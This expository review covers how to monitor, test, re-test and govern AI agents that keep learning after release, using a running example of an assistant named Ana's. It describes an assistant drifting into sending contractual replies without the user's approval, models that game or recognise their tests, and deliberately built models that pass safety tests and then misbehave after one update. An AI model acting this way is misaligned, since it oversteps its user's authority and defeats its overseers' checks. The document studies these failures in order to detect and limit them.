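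Wang reports accuracy as the chance that the monitor ranks a randomly chosen bad case above a good one, where guessing would give 0.5. The monitor scored 0.92 on 100 invented messages, but Wang had added sentences based on its earlier mistakes on those same messages. Wang gives a figure of 0.83 for messages from real sessions in the paper's summary, but writes in the main text that those results are still to come. Neither figure is good evidence yet of how accurate the monitor is.

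The monitor also reads the user's messages but not the agent's replies, so it can flag a request that invites bad work but would miss an agent that had begun to respond badly to ordinary requests. Across six models, each given 20 risky requests, the warnings raised the average safety score only from 0.83 to 0.84, which could easily be chance. Of the four measures, only resistance to inventing past agreements clearly improved, from 0.80 to 0.87.

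Other monitors follow the agent's own actions. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies CUSUM, which is closely related to the Page-Hinkley test, to signals from an agent's run. The method learns what is normal from healthy runs alone. SEABench's reasoning monitor instead judges one output at a time. In *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) measure how strongly each message influences the next, which requires no labels or healthy examples. They say they have not yet measured false alarms, missed changes or delay.

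Evidence from live products is scarce. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents by main topic. Only 14 focused on whether results hold over time, compared with 105 on behaviour in general.

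## Can future behaviour be tested, or limited, before release?

Monitoring can detect a change in an agent's behaviour only after users have started to encounter it. A developer could look for problems earlier by letting copies of the agent gain experience in simulation, or could make large changes less likely by restricting what the agent can learn. The simulation approach has been proposed in detail, but there are few results so far. More evidence supports the restrictions, but each makes the agent somewhat less useful.

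### Ageing copies in a simulator

Testing a learning agent after every change would be ideal, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible when each user's copy changes often and in its own way. They propose that evaluators sample histories the agent might go through before release, then use the results to forecast how the behaviour of particular copies will change.

The sampling takes place in a trajectory elicitation sandbox, a simulated environment where many copies of the agent work through long series of sessions in parallel. For Ana's assistant, each copy would have its own simulated user, inbox and calendar. Evaluators can script the inputs, which lets them repeat a situation exactly or stage an attack. They can also use simulated users who react to the agent, for example by becoming curt after answering too many questions. If the agent normally chooses its own next input,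 such as which website to read, the sandbox has to allow that too. Feedback may come from fixed rules, simulated people or the agent's review of its own work, and the copies learn from it in the same ways as the finished product.

At regular intervals, the evaluators pause learning and give every copy the same tests of capability and propensity. The results show how each copy changes over time, which behaviours the copies reach, and how often. Suppose evaluators simulate six months for 300 copies of Ana's assistant, and 18 of them start answering letters about contracts without showing the user (all figures made up). The evaluators can look for what those 18 histories have in common, perhaps an early note about skipping confirmation. They can also check how easily an attacker could lead one of the other 282 copies to the same behaviour.

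The same records can train a predictive monitor. Each training example combines a copy's state at one pause, the inputs it then received and its test results at a later pause. The monitor learns to predict the results from the state and inputs. It only has to predict how the copy will behave, not what its memory will contain. After release, it might estimate a 30% chance that Ana's assistant will be answering such letters alone within a month, which would give someone time to correct the note. Longer forecasts are harder because the assistant's own actions affect what it encounters next.

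Pacchiardi and colleagues want these forecasts to be calibrated, so that when copies are given a 30% chance of showing some behaviour, about 30% of them do. They also want the monitor to warn when a copy is becoming hard to predict or seems to be under attack. They expect the map of simulated histories to matter most for accidental drift, and the monitor to matter most for deliberate manipulation, because it can detect when a particular series of inputs is steering a copy towards unusual behaviour.

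Nobody has yet built the whole system. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an early example of forecasting, a statistical model by Bigelow and others that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence builds up in its context. This forecasting covers learning within one session, which is the simplest case.

### Small differences and separate end states

A forecast based on simulated copies assumes that copies in similar states will develop similarly. In a chaotic system they don't. A small initial difference $d_0$ between two copies grows roughly as

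$$d_n \approx d_0\, e^{\lambda n},$$

where $n$ counts sessions and $\lambda$, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. Suppose the difference between Ana's assistant and its closest simulated counterpart is 0.1% on some suitable scale and doubles every 20 sessions. It reaches 10% after about 133 sessions. A simulation that matched her assistant ten times more closely would extend the forecast by only 66 sessions. Weather forecasters face the same limit, although they know the governing equations well.

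Pacchiardi and colleagues think chaos is plausible in learning agents because their updates are complicated and non-linear. Randomness in the agent's outputs would not prevent chaos. Interacting with users might make the agent's behaviour more stable or more erratic, and both have happened with simple learners in games.

The other obstacle is that an agent may have several attractors, which are regions of behaviour that nearby trajectories move towards and stay in. An assistant whose user praises initiative might save notes that favour acting alone, retrieve them, act alone more often and save more such notes. An assistant with an anxious user might settle into asking about everything. If all the simulated users are like the anxious one, evaluators will never see the assistant settle into acting alone, however many copies they run.

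A bad run is therefore stronger evidence than a good one. If one simulated copy becomes dangerous after a history that real users could produce, the danger exists. If 300 independent copies all turn out well, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% of such histories go wrong. Among a million users, that still allows about 10,000 bad assistants. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 simulated histories, all of which would have to turn out well. Even that limit applies only to the kinds of history that the simulator generates, and an attacker can look for others. Similarly, a single pair of diverging copies can demonstrate chaos, but no number of pairs that stay together can rule it out.

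### Objections to the proposal

Perhaps no general-purpose learning agent can avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept this possibility and say that only experiments can settle the question. That is a fair answer, but forecasting over useful periods may still turn out to be impossible.

Developers might use red-teaming and trial fine-tuning before release to explore what a model could become. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that these methods ignore how a particular deployed copy is learning. They also doubt that existing output filters are sufficient, because a filter may miss a new capability or propensity, or detect it too late. For example, the reply that committed Ana to a higher rent, "Yes, happy to renew", would pass any filter for harmful text.

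Researchers in traditional online learning test a system after each step. This works for one learner with a few well-defined tasks, but a general-purpose agent that learns separately for each user becomes many different copies, with far too many combinations of copy and task to test.

The remaining objection is that users can already build new kinds of agent around a released model, so nobody can test them all in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that these agents also learn, so the same methods would help to evaluate them. This is their weakest answer, because although the methods may suit any one of these agents, simulating months of experience for thousands of them would be much harder.

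### Making months of memory

A simulated history also has to resemble a real one. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites Alex Mallen's point that developers may be able to fabricate a memory as large as a real agent's, but will find it much harder to reproduce its chains of cause and effect. In March, Ana's assistant might concede a point to the landlord and note that this saved time. In May it might rely on that note to concede something larger, and that concession might change how the landlord writes in July. A thousand unrelated invented notes could make the memory as large, but they would not be linked in this way.

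A sandbox could produce these chains by running the agents through months of tasks, but this takes a lot of computation. At 20 tasks a day, half a year for 300 copies comes to about 1.1 million tasks, before any tests. Developers could instead examine real copies at intervals after release, which also takes considerable resources, or test agents without a realistic memory and hope that the results hold for agents with one. The essay gives a cautiously optimistic view of this last option for agents whose memory is text and whose changes are limited. The experiments on stored lessons and compaction are a reason for doubt, since agents that had looked safe without a history behaved worse with one.

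Some of the software needed to test agents over many sessions now exists. *SCLATE* (2026) describes a system that runs unmodified agents with their own harnesses and memories. It schedules events, carries the agent's state across restarts and records every call to the model, noting whether the harness or the memory system made it. Evaluators could use these records to trace a bad action to the memory behind it. They would still need to make the simulated users realistic.

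### When a test becomes a lesson

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that an agent that learns from everything it does may learn to pass its tests instead of becoming safe. A better score on a later test could mean that the agent has become safer, or only that it has become familiar with the questions.

An agent can't learn directly from a test if the evaluators pause its learning, test a disposable copy, and store nothing from the test in the original. But the results can still influence the agent through its developer. If the developer tries many updates and keeps those that pass, some of those will have passed only because they suit the test. The agent can also find test questions through a web search if they become public.

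In the working note *Rethinking Evaluation for Agents That Never Stop Learning*, jbarnes850 proposes a program that generates new tasks from real ones, for example by renaming files, changing constraints or adding distractions. The program would concentrate on tasks near the limit of what the agent can do, and a frozen copy of the agent would take the test. Each test would include a few unchanged "anchor" tasks so that its results could be compared with earlier ones, using statistical methods from educational testing to adjust for differences in difficulty.

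However, the anchors are the tasks the agent is most likely to memorise, and if it does, the new tasks will seem to have become harder. The note also does not establish whether this kind of linking works when the agent is changing. Evaluators could replace some anchors in each round and compare the agent with its release version on the whole set, much as SEABench pairs evolving agents with unchanged copies.

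### What SEA-Eval measures

*SEA-Eval* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on short sequences of tasks. It combines 32 web-browsing and computer-use tasks into 92 sequences. In one type of sequence, the agent does the same task three times and then two variants of it, such as a search for a different item. In another, the agent does three unrelated tasks between its first and last attempts at a task. The benchmark can also start an agent with 20 irrelevant skills in its memory, to test whether they interfere.

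The two main measures are the success rate and the number of tokens the agent uses. An agent that learns a good method should need fewer tokens the next time. Jiang and colleagues call it "pseudo-evolution" when an agent keeps completing tasks without becoming more efficient or reliable.

The table shows average tokens, in thousands, for the repeated sequences built from easy tasks. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 except Codex, which used GPT-5.5.

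| Agent | First run | Third run | First variant | Second variant | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 64 | 96 | 140 | 95.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,119 | 869 | 898 | 96.7% |
| Hermes Agent | 356 | 227 | 234 | 299 | 65.0% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 100 | 172 | 105 | 91.7% |
| Codex | 129 | 115 | 107 | 158 | 85.0% |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw succeeded about equally often, so a test that measured only success would have missed that, by the third run, OpenClaw was using nearly 18 times as many tokens as GenericAgent.

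Jiang and colleagues say that OpenClaw barely improved with repetition, because its token use on the median task hardly changed. Yet its average token use fell by 41% between the first and third runs, and was down 53% by the second variant, so it must have used far fewer tokens on some tasks. Claude Code kept a larger share of its token savings on that variant than GenericAgent did (58% against 30%), though GenericAgent ranked first overall. With only 12 easy tasks, a few unusual runs can change such comparisons. Hermes Agent, Claude Code and Codex also had a 15-minute time limit, which lowered their success rates somewhat.

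Interrupting the agents with unrelated tasks revealed a difference between them that repeating the same task could not. After three such tasks, GenericAgent's median use was still 35% below its starting level on the original task and 29% below on a variant. OpenClaw used 13% less on the original task but 22% more on the variant. Jiang and colleagues found that OpenClaw had sometimes memorised an answer instead of learning a method.

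None of these measures covers safety, which Jiang and colleagues leave to later work, and some could improve as an agent becomes less safe. When Ana's assistant stopped showing her drafts, it saved tokens. It also gave her fewer chances to correct it, and SEA-Eval treats a falling rate of corrections as a sign that an agent is adapting to its user. A safety evaluator could reuse the streams but would need to add harmful requests and cases where the agent should ask. The token counts also give an idea of how much computation longer tests would need. At 100,000 tokens a task, the 300 simulated half-years would take over 100 billion tokens.

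Adding a memory system does not always help an agent learn more. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a system gains from experience, separately from what it could already do. Keeping past work in the context window gave better results than dedicated memory systems, and agents often inferred too much from their latest observations. If a memory system adds little, a developer can restrict it without losing much performance.

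### Limits that keep a test relevant

If evaluators cannot explore every possible history, a developer can try to reduce the number of places a history can lead. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest choosing learning methods that remain predictable. One option is a contractive update rule, which brings any two copies closer together whenever they receive the same input. If $F(z, x)$ is the new state after input $x$, then

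$$\lVert F(z,x) - F(z',x)\rVert \le c\,\lVert z - z'\rVert \quad\text{with } c < 1.$$

With $c = 0.9$, an initial difference between copies that receive the same inputs shrinks to 0.5% of its size after 50 updates, which rules out both chaos and separate end states. But the rule treats everything in the state alike, so the effect of a correction from Ana also shrinks to 0.5% of its original size after 50 further updates, and the agent cannot remember anything for long. In practice, copies won't receive the same inputs, because users respond differently to different copies, so the rule alone guarantees nothing about an agent and its user together.

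#### Memory that people can read

The least drastic limit is to keep everything the agent learns in plain text. People and programs can then inspect the agent's memory, filter new entries and delete old ones. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that monitors can check this memory as well as the agent's actions and written reasoning.

SEABench's results are a reason to prefer text over software, since its monitor missed far more of the failures that came from tools and skills. But a reviewer can miss a problem even in readable text, and could easily have approved Ana's note about short replies.

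How much capability an agent loses by learning only through text, with its weights fixed, depends on what it has to learn. Text may be enough for most office work. The essay quotes Steven Byrnes's argument that inventing new fields of research would require changes to the weights, because a fixed model could not hold centuries of unfamiliar ideas in its context. If agents with unrestricted weight updates prove much more capable, competition from openly available ones may push companies to release them too.

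#### A maximum distance from the tested version

To enforce the limit on drift that Barez proposes, someone has to choose how to measure an agent's distance from the tested version.

The easiest limit to enforce is one on how far the weights can move from their released values. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) applies this idea to models stored in a compressed, 4-bit form. Reviews, tests and approvals all apply to one released file, and the paper describes losing that certification as the main drawback of learning after release. Its method lets the running model learn without changing the released file, and the paper proves that training cannot move the weights outside a fixed set. This limits the weights but not behaviour, so an agent whose weights stay inside the set could still learn an unwanted habit.

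A small change in weights can have a large effect, and no test of the original model can rule this out. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by $w_1 w_2$ gives the same outputs whether its weights are 1 and 1 or 100 and 0.01, because both products are 1. If a training step then lowers each weight by 0.001 times the other, the first version will multiply its input by 0.998 and the second by −9.0, although no weight has moved by more than 0.1.

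*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of this result. Under mild conditions, a model can pass every possible test of its inputs and outputs and still give a forbidden answer after one training step on harmless data. The researchers also built such language models by rewarding good behaviour before a single unrelated update and bad behaviour after it. The models passed standard tests of privacy, refusal or honesty before the update and failed them afterwards. Larger models could hide more of this behaviour.

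Bakman and colleagues showed that this effect is possible, but they had to train for it and ordinary training does not reward it, so it may not be common. Their result is a reason to try out typical updates before release and test the updated copies as well as the original. A simulator that runs the agent's real learning process does this automatically.

Developers can also limit how much experience an agent accumulates. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose gated adaptation, in which the agent stops learning before forecasts of its behaviour become unreliable. If evaluators had simulated six months of use, an assistant could start afresh every six months. Ana would then have to teach it her preferences twice a year.

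#### Tests before each update, and a way back

A developer can hold each update until it passes regression tests, which check that a new version still does what the old one did. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends comparing a retrained model with a frozen baseline and keeping the old checkpoint in case the new one fails. It also warns that periodic tests do not suit a model that learns continuously, because such a model never has a stable version to test.

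*G-CAST* (2026) reports on gated updates for a shopping agent in commercial use. Each new checkpoint replaced the old one only after passing a growing set of tests, which covered earlier skills as well as new tools and procedures. The agent kept more of its old abilities and adapted better, whereas a fixed checkpoint became substantially worse as demands grew. This is one application, built mainly on one family of models, and the gains were in skill at the job, but it shows that freezing an agent also has drawbacks. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, argues that freezing an agent while the world changes only postpones the problem.

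Evaluators have to compare each update with the version they approved, because small losses could otherwise add up unnoticed. *ContinualDrive* (2026) avoids this by scoring successive updates of a self-driving car's planner against the deployed version. It also counts the cases that got worse. If an update fixes 70 of 1,000 situations but causes failures in 50 others, the success rate rises by two percentage points, even though some of those 50 may be situations that the car had always handled safely.

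Even a good test lets some unsafe updates through. Suppose 10% of proposed updates are unsafe, the test misses 5% of those, and safe updates always pass. About 0.55% of accepted updates are then unsafe, and the chance of at least one among 100 accepted updates is 43%. Testing each update before accepting it is also more practical for shared updates than for personal ones, since nobody can run a full set of tests every time an assistant writes a note about one user.

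When a bad update gets through, the operator can restore an earlier version. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest automatic circuit-breakers, which would pause or reverse learning when a monitor's forecasts become unreliable. Rollback is simple if the operator has kept the old state, but it discards everything useful the agent has learned since. If the operator needs 12 days to detect a harmful change, users lose at least 12 days of corrections. Restoring an earlier version of the assistant also doesn't withdraw Ana's reply to her landlord.

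#### Parts that cannot learn

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also proposes separating the stable parts, which hold the safety behaviour, from the parts that can learn. This looks difficult to do inside a model's weights, because Ponkshe and colleagues found no simple separation between safety and other learning.

Limits are easier to enforce from outside the model. Software can require Ana's approval for any message to her landlord, whatever the assistant has learned, and the model cannot bypass this check if it has no permission to change it. Jiang and colleagues likewise recommend enforcing limits through permissions and isolated environments, since a learning agent's own safeguards can fail along with its memory. But Ana would be interrupted even for a message about a dripping tap, because she could never teach the assistant that such a message is safe to send. Fixed checks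 also work only for harms that somebody can describe in advance, and a program can recognise a landlord's address more reliably than a misleading sentence.

#### Repeated character training

A developer might accept that learning will weaken some of a model's good habits, and restore them regularly. One way to do this is character training, which teaches a model the values and manner its developer intends. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests doing a small amount of this training each day for agents whose weights change, before the updated model returns to service. The developer could also use the daily training to respond to a new failure within a day, which should be more robust than adding another instruction to the system prompt.

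Direct evidence for daily training is lacking. The closest evidence comes from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments with replay, in which protection could also lead to many more refusals of harmless requests. *Beyond Static Models* describes a gentler version, which trains on current preferences and adds a penalty for departing from earlier approved behaviour. The strength of the penalty is hard to choose because rules and social norms change, and a strong penalty would also preserve behaviour that has become wrong.

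Corrections could also become less effective over time. *An Emergent Mirage* points to evidence that neural networks gradually lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things, as training continues. A model that has lost plasticity might stop responding to corrective training. If a model is very plastic, what it learns from the next day's work could undo the correction. Regular tests would show which problem was occurring, but only in the behaviour they cover.

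### Reading the model's internals

All of these tests measure what an agent does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests also checking whether the mechanisms inside the model that produce safe behaviour are still there. If researchers knew, say, the 50 internal features that implement refusal, a program could examine them after every update. That might take much less work than testing thousands of prompts, and could reveal damage before any behaviour changed.

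The comparison with brakes assumes that researchers can identify the mechanism and that it stays in the same place as the model learns. The initiative acknowledges that methods for tracking a mechanism as a model learns are immature. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that whether a model's refusal direction survived was a poor guide to its safety, which counts against the simplest version of the idea.

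Researchers have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering models to narrower problems with measurable results. Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now concentrates on safety work that could help within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey considers this work urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may catch less.

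One of the more promising methods translates a model's internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in text and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. A good reconstruction means the text carried much of the information in the pattern. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output did not mention this. Other methods supported these findings.

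A translator that describes a model's internal representations could help evaluators tell whether a learning agent's better score reflects safer behaviour or better recognition of tests. But its training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so a description can be plausible and wrong. Each description also covers only what the model is representing at one moment, so it may miss a tendency that the current input does not bring out. If the agent's weights change, researchers would also have to check that the translator still works on the updated model.

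Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in monitors for its deployed models, but its interpretability team judged in December 2026 that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools can add evidence to behavioural tests and help to explain a known failure. To certify that an updated model is still safe, researchers would first need to show, over many updates, that the model fails the internal check when its behaviour becomes unsafe and passes when it doesn't. Nobody has shown this for a model that keeps learning in use.

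## When must a changed system be tested again?

Drift alarms and saved copies are of little use unless somebody has to act on them. A re-evaluation trigger is a condition, set in advance, that requires a system to be tested again. Regulators and developers already use such triggers, but they differ on what counts as a change, who decides whether one has happened, and what follows. Most triggers are designed for changes that a company makes on purpose, but the notes an assistant takes change its behaviour without anyone deciding that they should.

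### Medical devices that change according to a plan

In the United States, a manufacturer needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell most medical devices that carry a significant risk, and normally needs it again for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This rule works better for an artificial hip than for a program that its maker retrains on every new batch of scans.

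Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews a manufacturer's planned changes together with the device, and the manufacturer can later make them without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that this may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

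Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists three parts of a plan: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that looks for eye disease in photographs from one type of camera might name two more cameras that the manufacturer intends to support. The methods would cover where the new photographs come from, how staff keep test images out of the training data, and what score the retrained program must reach, such as 90% of diseased eyes detected with each camera. The impact assessment would set out the benefits and risks of the change. Under the plan, the manufacturer could release the retrained program if it detected 93%, but not if it detected 86%.

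A learning device can keep changing without new approval, as long as each change is of a kind the manufacturer's plan describes and passes the test the plan prescribes. A new disease would be outside the plan. The manufacturer runs the tests, but the FDA approves the pass mark before anyone knows the result. A plan can cover updates that software makes automatically, or that differ from one hospital to another. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the FDA's guidance also sets out when a modification still requires a new submission.

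This works because the device has a narrow task with a measurable result. Nobody could list in advance the notes that Ana's assistant will write about her, but a developer could plan for kinds of notes. The developer might let the assistant learn her preferred tone and meeting times without a new test, but require one before the assistant acts on anything resembling a permission.

### Learning systems under EU law

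The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. The provider, usually the developer, must do a conformity assessment before putting such a system on the market, to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters like accuracy and human oversight. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that it did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

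Under Article 43 of the Act, a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change to the system and its performance in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The idea is similar to the FDA's, but for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The same company therefore writes the plan, judges whether a change falls within it and decides whether to assess the system again, although the authorities can investigate later.

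Article 15 adds a rule on feedback loops, like the one in which a lender's predictions helped to cause the defaults it predicted. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs shape later inputs, and must address any loops that remain. Providers also need a post-market monitoring system, which collects and analyses performance data throughout the system's life. This monitoring could reveal an unplanned change, but only if the data cover the behaviour that changed.

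Under the Act as adopted, most of these rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the current text of the law. An assistant for private mail, like Ana's, is probably not high-risk, so the Act's clearest rules on continued learning would not apply to it.

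Separate duties for general-purpose models, including the large language models behind most assistants, began to apply in August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how developers can meet them. For the most powerful models, a developer that signs the code writes a report on why the risks are acceptable and when that reasoning would no longer hold. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the reasoning. The code's examples include further training, access to new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and serious incidents. The developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

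Under the code, a developer that deliberately makes a change calling for a new report must finish the assessment before releasing the change. If behaviour drifts by itself, the duty to update starts only when the developer becomes aware of the drift.

### What prompts the leading developers to test again

The table lists the triggers for retesting in three developers' frameworks for managing the most severe risks of their models: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

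| Developer | What triggers a new assessment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every 3 to 6 months, for all public models. Also the release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks (within 30 days) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, an agent that substantially extends what AI can do, a change in deployment that makes the old reports inapplicable, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | An internal Safety Advisory Group rules on unclear cases, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on safeguards |
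| Google DeepMind | The first outside release of a new frontier model, or a later version whose greater capability could materially undermine the case for accepting its risks | Google DeepMind's internal governance bodies |

Google DeepMind calls the last of these a "substantial modification", but it means something different from the EU's term. A new version qualifies only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company believes that this could undermine its earlier justification. The company checks this by comparing versions at the end of a post-training run, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. A model that became less willing to refuse but gained no capability would not qualify.

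Anthropic's calendar is useful because it requires a new report even if nobody has noticed a change. (Google DeepMind also makes periodic assessments, but only of the risk from misaligned models that have reached a certain level of stealth and situational awareness.) But a short interval between tests can lead to rushed, lower-quality work. Anthropic (2026) records that one round of tests in 2024 finished three days late, and that the company extended the interval from three months to six for this reason.

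In each case the developer decides whether its own trigger has been met. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises that framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability. The criticism applies to some extent to all three, since terms like "significant" and "material" leave much to the judgement of whoever applies them. But internal triggers can work quickly. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how a few days of tests on the company's unreleased Astra model led it to conclude that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capabilities. The company announced this the next day.

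### Does memory count as a change?

None of these triggers mentions accumulated memory or learning about individual users. OpenAI's comes closest, because its examples of a changed deployment include significant new features and letting customers fine-tune a model. Adding memory to a product for the first time could qualify. But a note that the assistant later saves to memory would be hard to describe as a new deployment, even if it changes the assistant more than launching the feature did. Google DeepMind makes its comparison after a post-training run, and saving a note involves no training.

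A developer could still respond if it learned of a problem. OpenAI has committed to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, and Google DeepMind may revise its risk assessments based on what it sees after release. Anthropic's regular reports have to cover the behaviour of every public model, so its staff could choose to test models with full memories, but the triggers don't require them to.

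The frameworks are also concerned with much more serious harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No developer's framework will require a test if Ana's assistant commits her to a higher rent, and it would be unreasonable to expect one to. This gap in the frameworks matters more for an agent that picks up hacking skills over months of security work, as CodeBot does in Barez's example.

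*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a scheme from the robotics company Wybe Labs, does treat learning as a category in its own right. It gives each robot permission for one type of task at one site and limits its autonomy according to how it learns. On a scale from 0 to 5, a robot that is frozen or changes only through gated updates can reach level 4, one that learns on site level 3, and one that learns from a whole fleet normally level 2. If a robot stops meeting its conditions, *ARC* automatically suspends its permission and lowers it by one level.

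The automatic drop is a good idea, because the usual incentive is to keep a working product running. The thresholds are less convincing. To earn level 3 in a care home, a robot needs at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one intervention in 400 hours. Even 400 hours with no interventions would show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the permitted rate. Eide and Holt acknowledge that they have not validated these values.

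### Evidence with an expiry date

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Google DeepMind requires a safety case before it releases a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. If the system keeps learning, the argument also needs to cover how long the evidence will stay valid.

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *The AI Evaluability Gap*, argue that confidence in a decision declines as its evidence ages, even if the system has not deteriorated. They illustrate this with the formula

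$$C(t) = C_0\, e^{-\lambda t},$$

where $C_0$ is the confidence at the time of the test and $\lambda$ is the rate of decay. If a decision requires confidence of at least $\tau$, the next test is due after

$$t = \frac{\ln(C_0/\tau)}{\lambda}.$$

If confidence starts at 0.95, must stay above 0.80 and decays at 2% a month, the evidence lasts about 8.6 months. At 20% a month, it lasts 26 days. Srivastava and Sah conclude that the measured rate of decay should determine the interval between tests, rather than a fixed schedule. Nobody has measured either that rate or Barez's half-life for a learning agent. Srivastava and Sah also warn that real decay is often sudden. No smooth curve would have predicted the effect of a single note in Ana's profile.

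Conditions that invalidate evidence early can deal with sudden changes. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, includes a register of evidence. Each entry records the claim the evidence supports, the exact configuration tested, a review date, an optional expiry date and the events that invalidate the evidence. The configuration includes the model, prompts, tools and permissions, as well as memory, which the developers' triggers omit.

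A change to the system does not necessarily invalidate every entry. Each entry lists the components it depends on and how strongly, and the consequence varies with the size of the change.

| Dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

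"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the evidence can support the existing authorisation only until a deadline, and cannot support any new one. If the evidence becomes invalid, the claim returns to "unresolved", which Srivastava insists does not mean safe.

Srivastava works through an invented customer-service agent that can issue refunds. One claim is that a check on the company's server blocks any refund over the limit, regardless of the model's output. For a small pilot, the check may fail at most 10% of the time. In the first test it blocks all 25 forced attempts, but that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.7%, so the claim stays unresolved. After engineers add an independent authorisation service, the check blocks 60 out of 60, which lowers the upper limit on the failure rate to 6.0% and supports the claim. A major change of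 model would then invalidate that evidence, but a small edit to the prompt would not.

Srivastava states that the method has not been tested on a real system. Srivastava also led the work on evidence decay, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea. A more specific weakness for learning agents is that the register does not model the combined effect of many small changes, and Srivastava leaves each organisation to set its own cumulative limit. For an assistant that learns by writing one line at a time, that limit would be the most important rule in the register.

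### An entry for Ana's assistant

Suppose the maker of Ana's assistant wants to let it send some messages without asking. An entry in such a register might look like this (all details are made up).

- *Claim:* when a message would commit Ana to a payment or a contract, the assistant sends it without her approval less than 1% of the time.
- *Evidence:* on 1 March, testers gave disposable copies of her assistant 300 varied letters about leases, bills and subscriptions, and every copy asked first.
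- *Configuration:* the model version, the harness, the assistant's permissions, and its profile, notes and skills as they stood that day.
- *Expiry:* 30 May, 90 days after the test.
- *Triggers:* a new model version, a new permission, any note or skill about sending or confirming messages, any 20 new notes on other subjects, or one commitment sent without approval.

By the rule of three, 300 clean results are just enough to support the claim, provided the letters are independent and resemble the ones Ana receives. The 90 days are a guess. Srivastava's default for the most closely watched systems is also 90 days, but no data support that figure either.

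When the assistant writes "User wants short replies sent without confirmation", the note sets off a trigger, and the result depends on how the maker classifies the change. An engineer might call it a patch because it adds one sentence to a text file. The table would then require only a review, and a busy reviewer could easily approve a note about short replies. If the maker instead classifies changes by what they might allow the assistant to do, the note is a major change to a critical component. The evidence becomes invalid, and the assistant goes back to showing Ana every draft until it passes the test again.

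That fallback should be automatic, as in Eide and Holt's scheme, because if the trigger only adds a task to somebody's list, the assistant could keep sending messages for weeks. The fallback would temporarily take away some of the convenience Ana asked for.

A fixed approval check outside the model would need far fewer tests, because no note can invalidate the evidence that it works. Developers will have much less to retest if their most serious claims depend on parts that cannot learn.

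### The cost of testing again and again

Testing every assistant in full would be impractical. If a million assistants each set off a trigger once a month, giving each one 300 letters would take 300 million tests a month. The maker could instead pick 300 assistants at random from all those with a similar note and give them one letter each. That would bound the group's average failure rate but could miss a few badly affected assistants.

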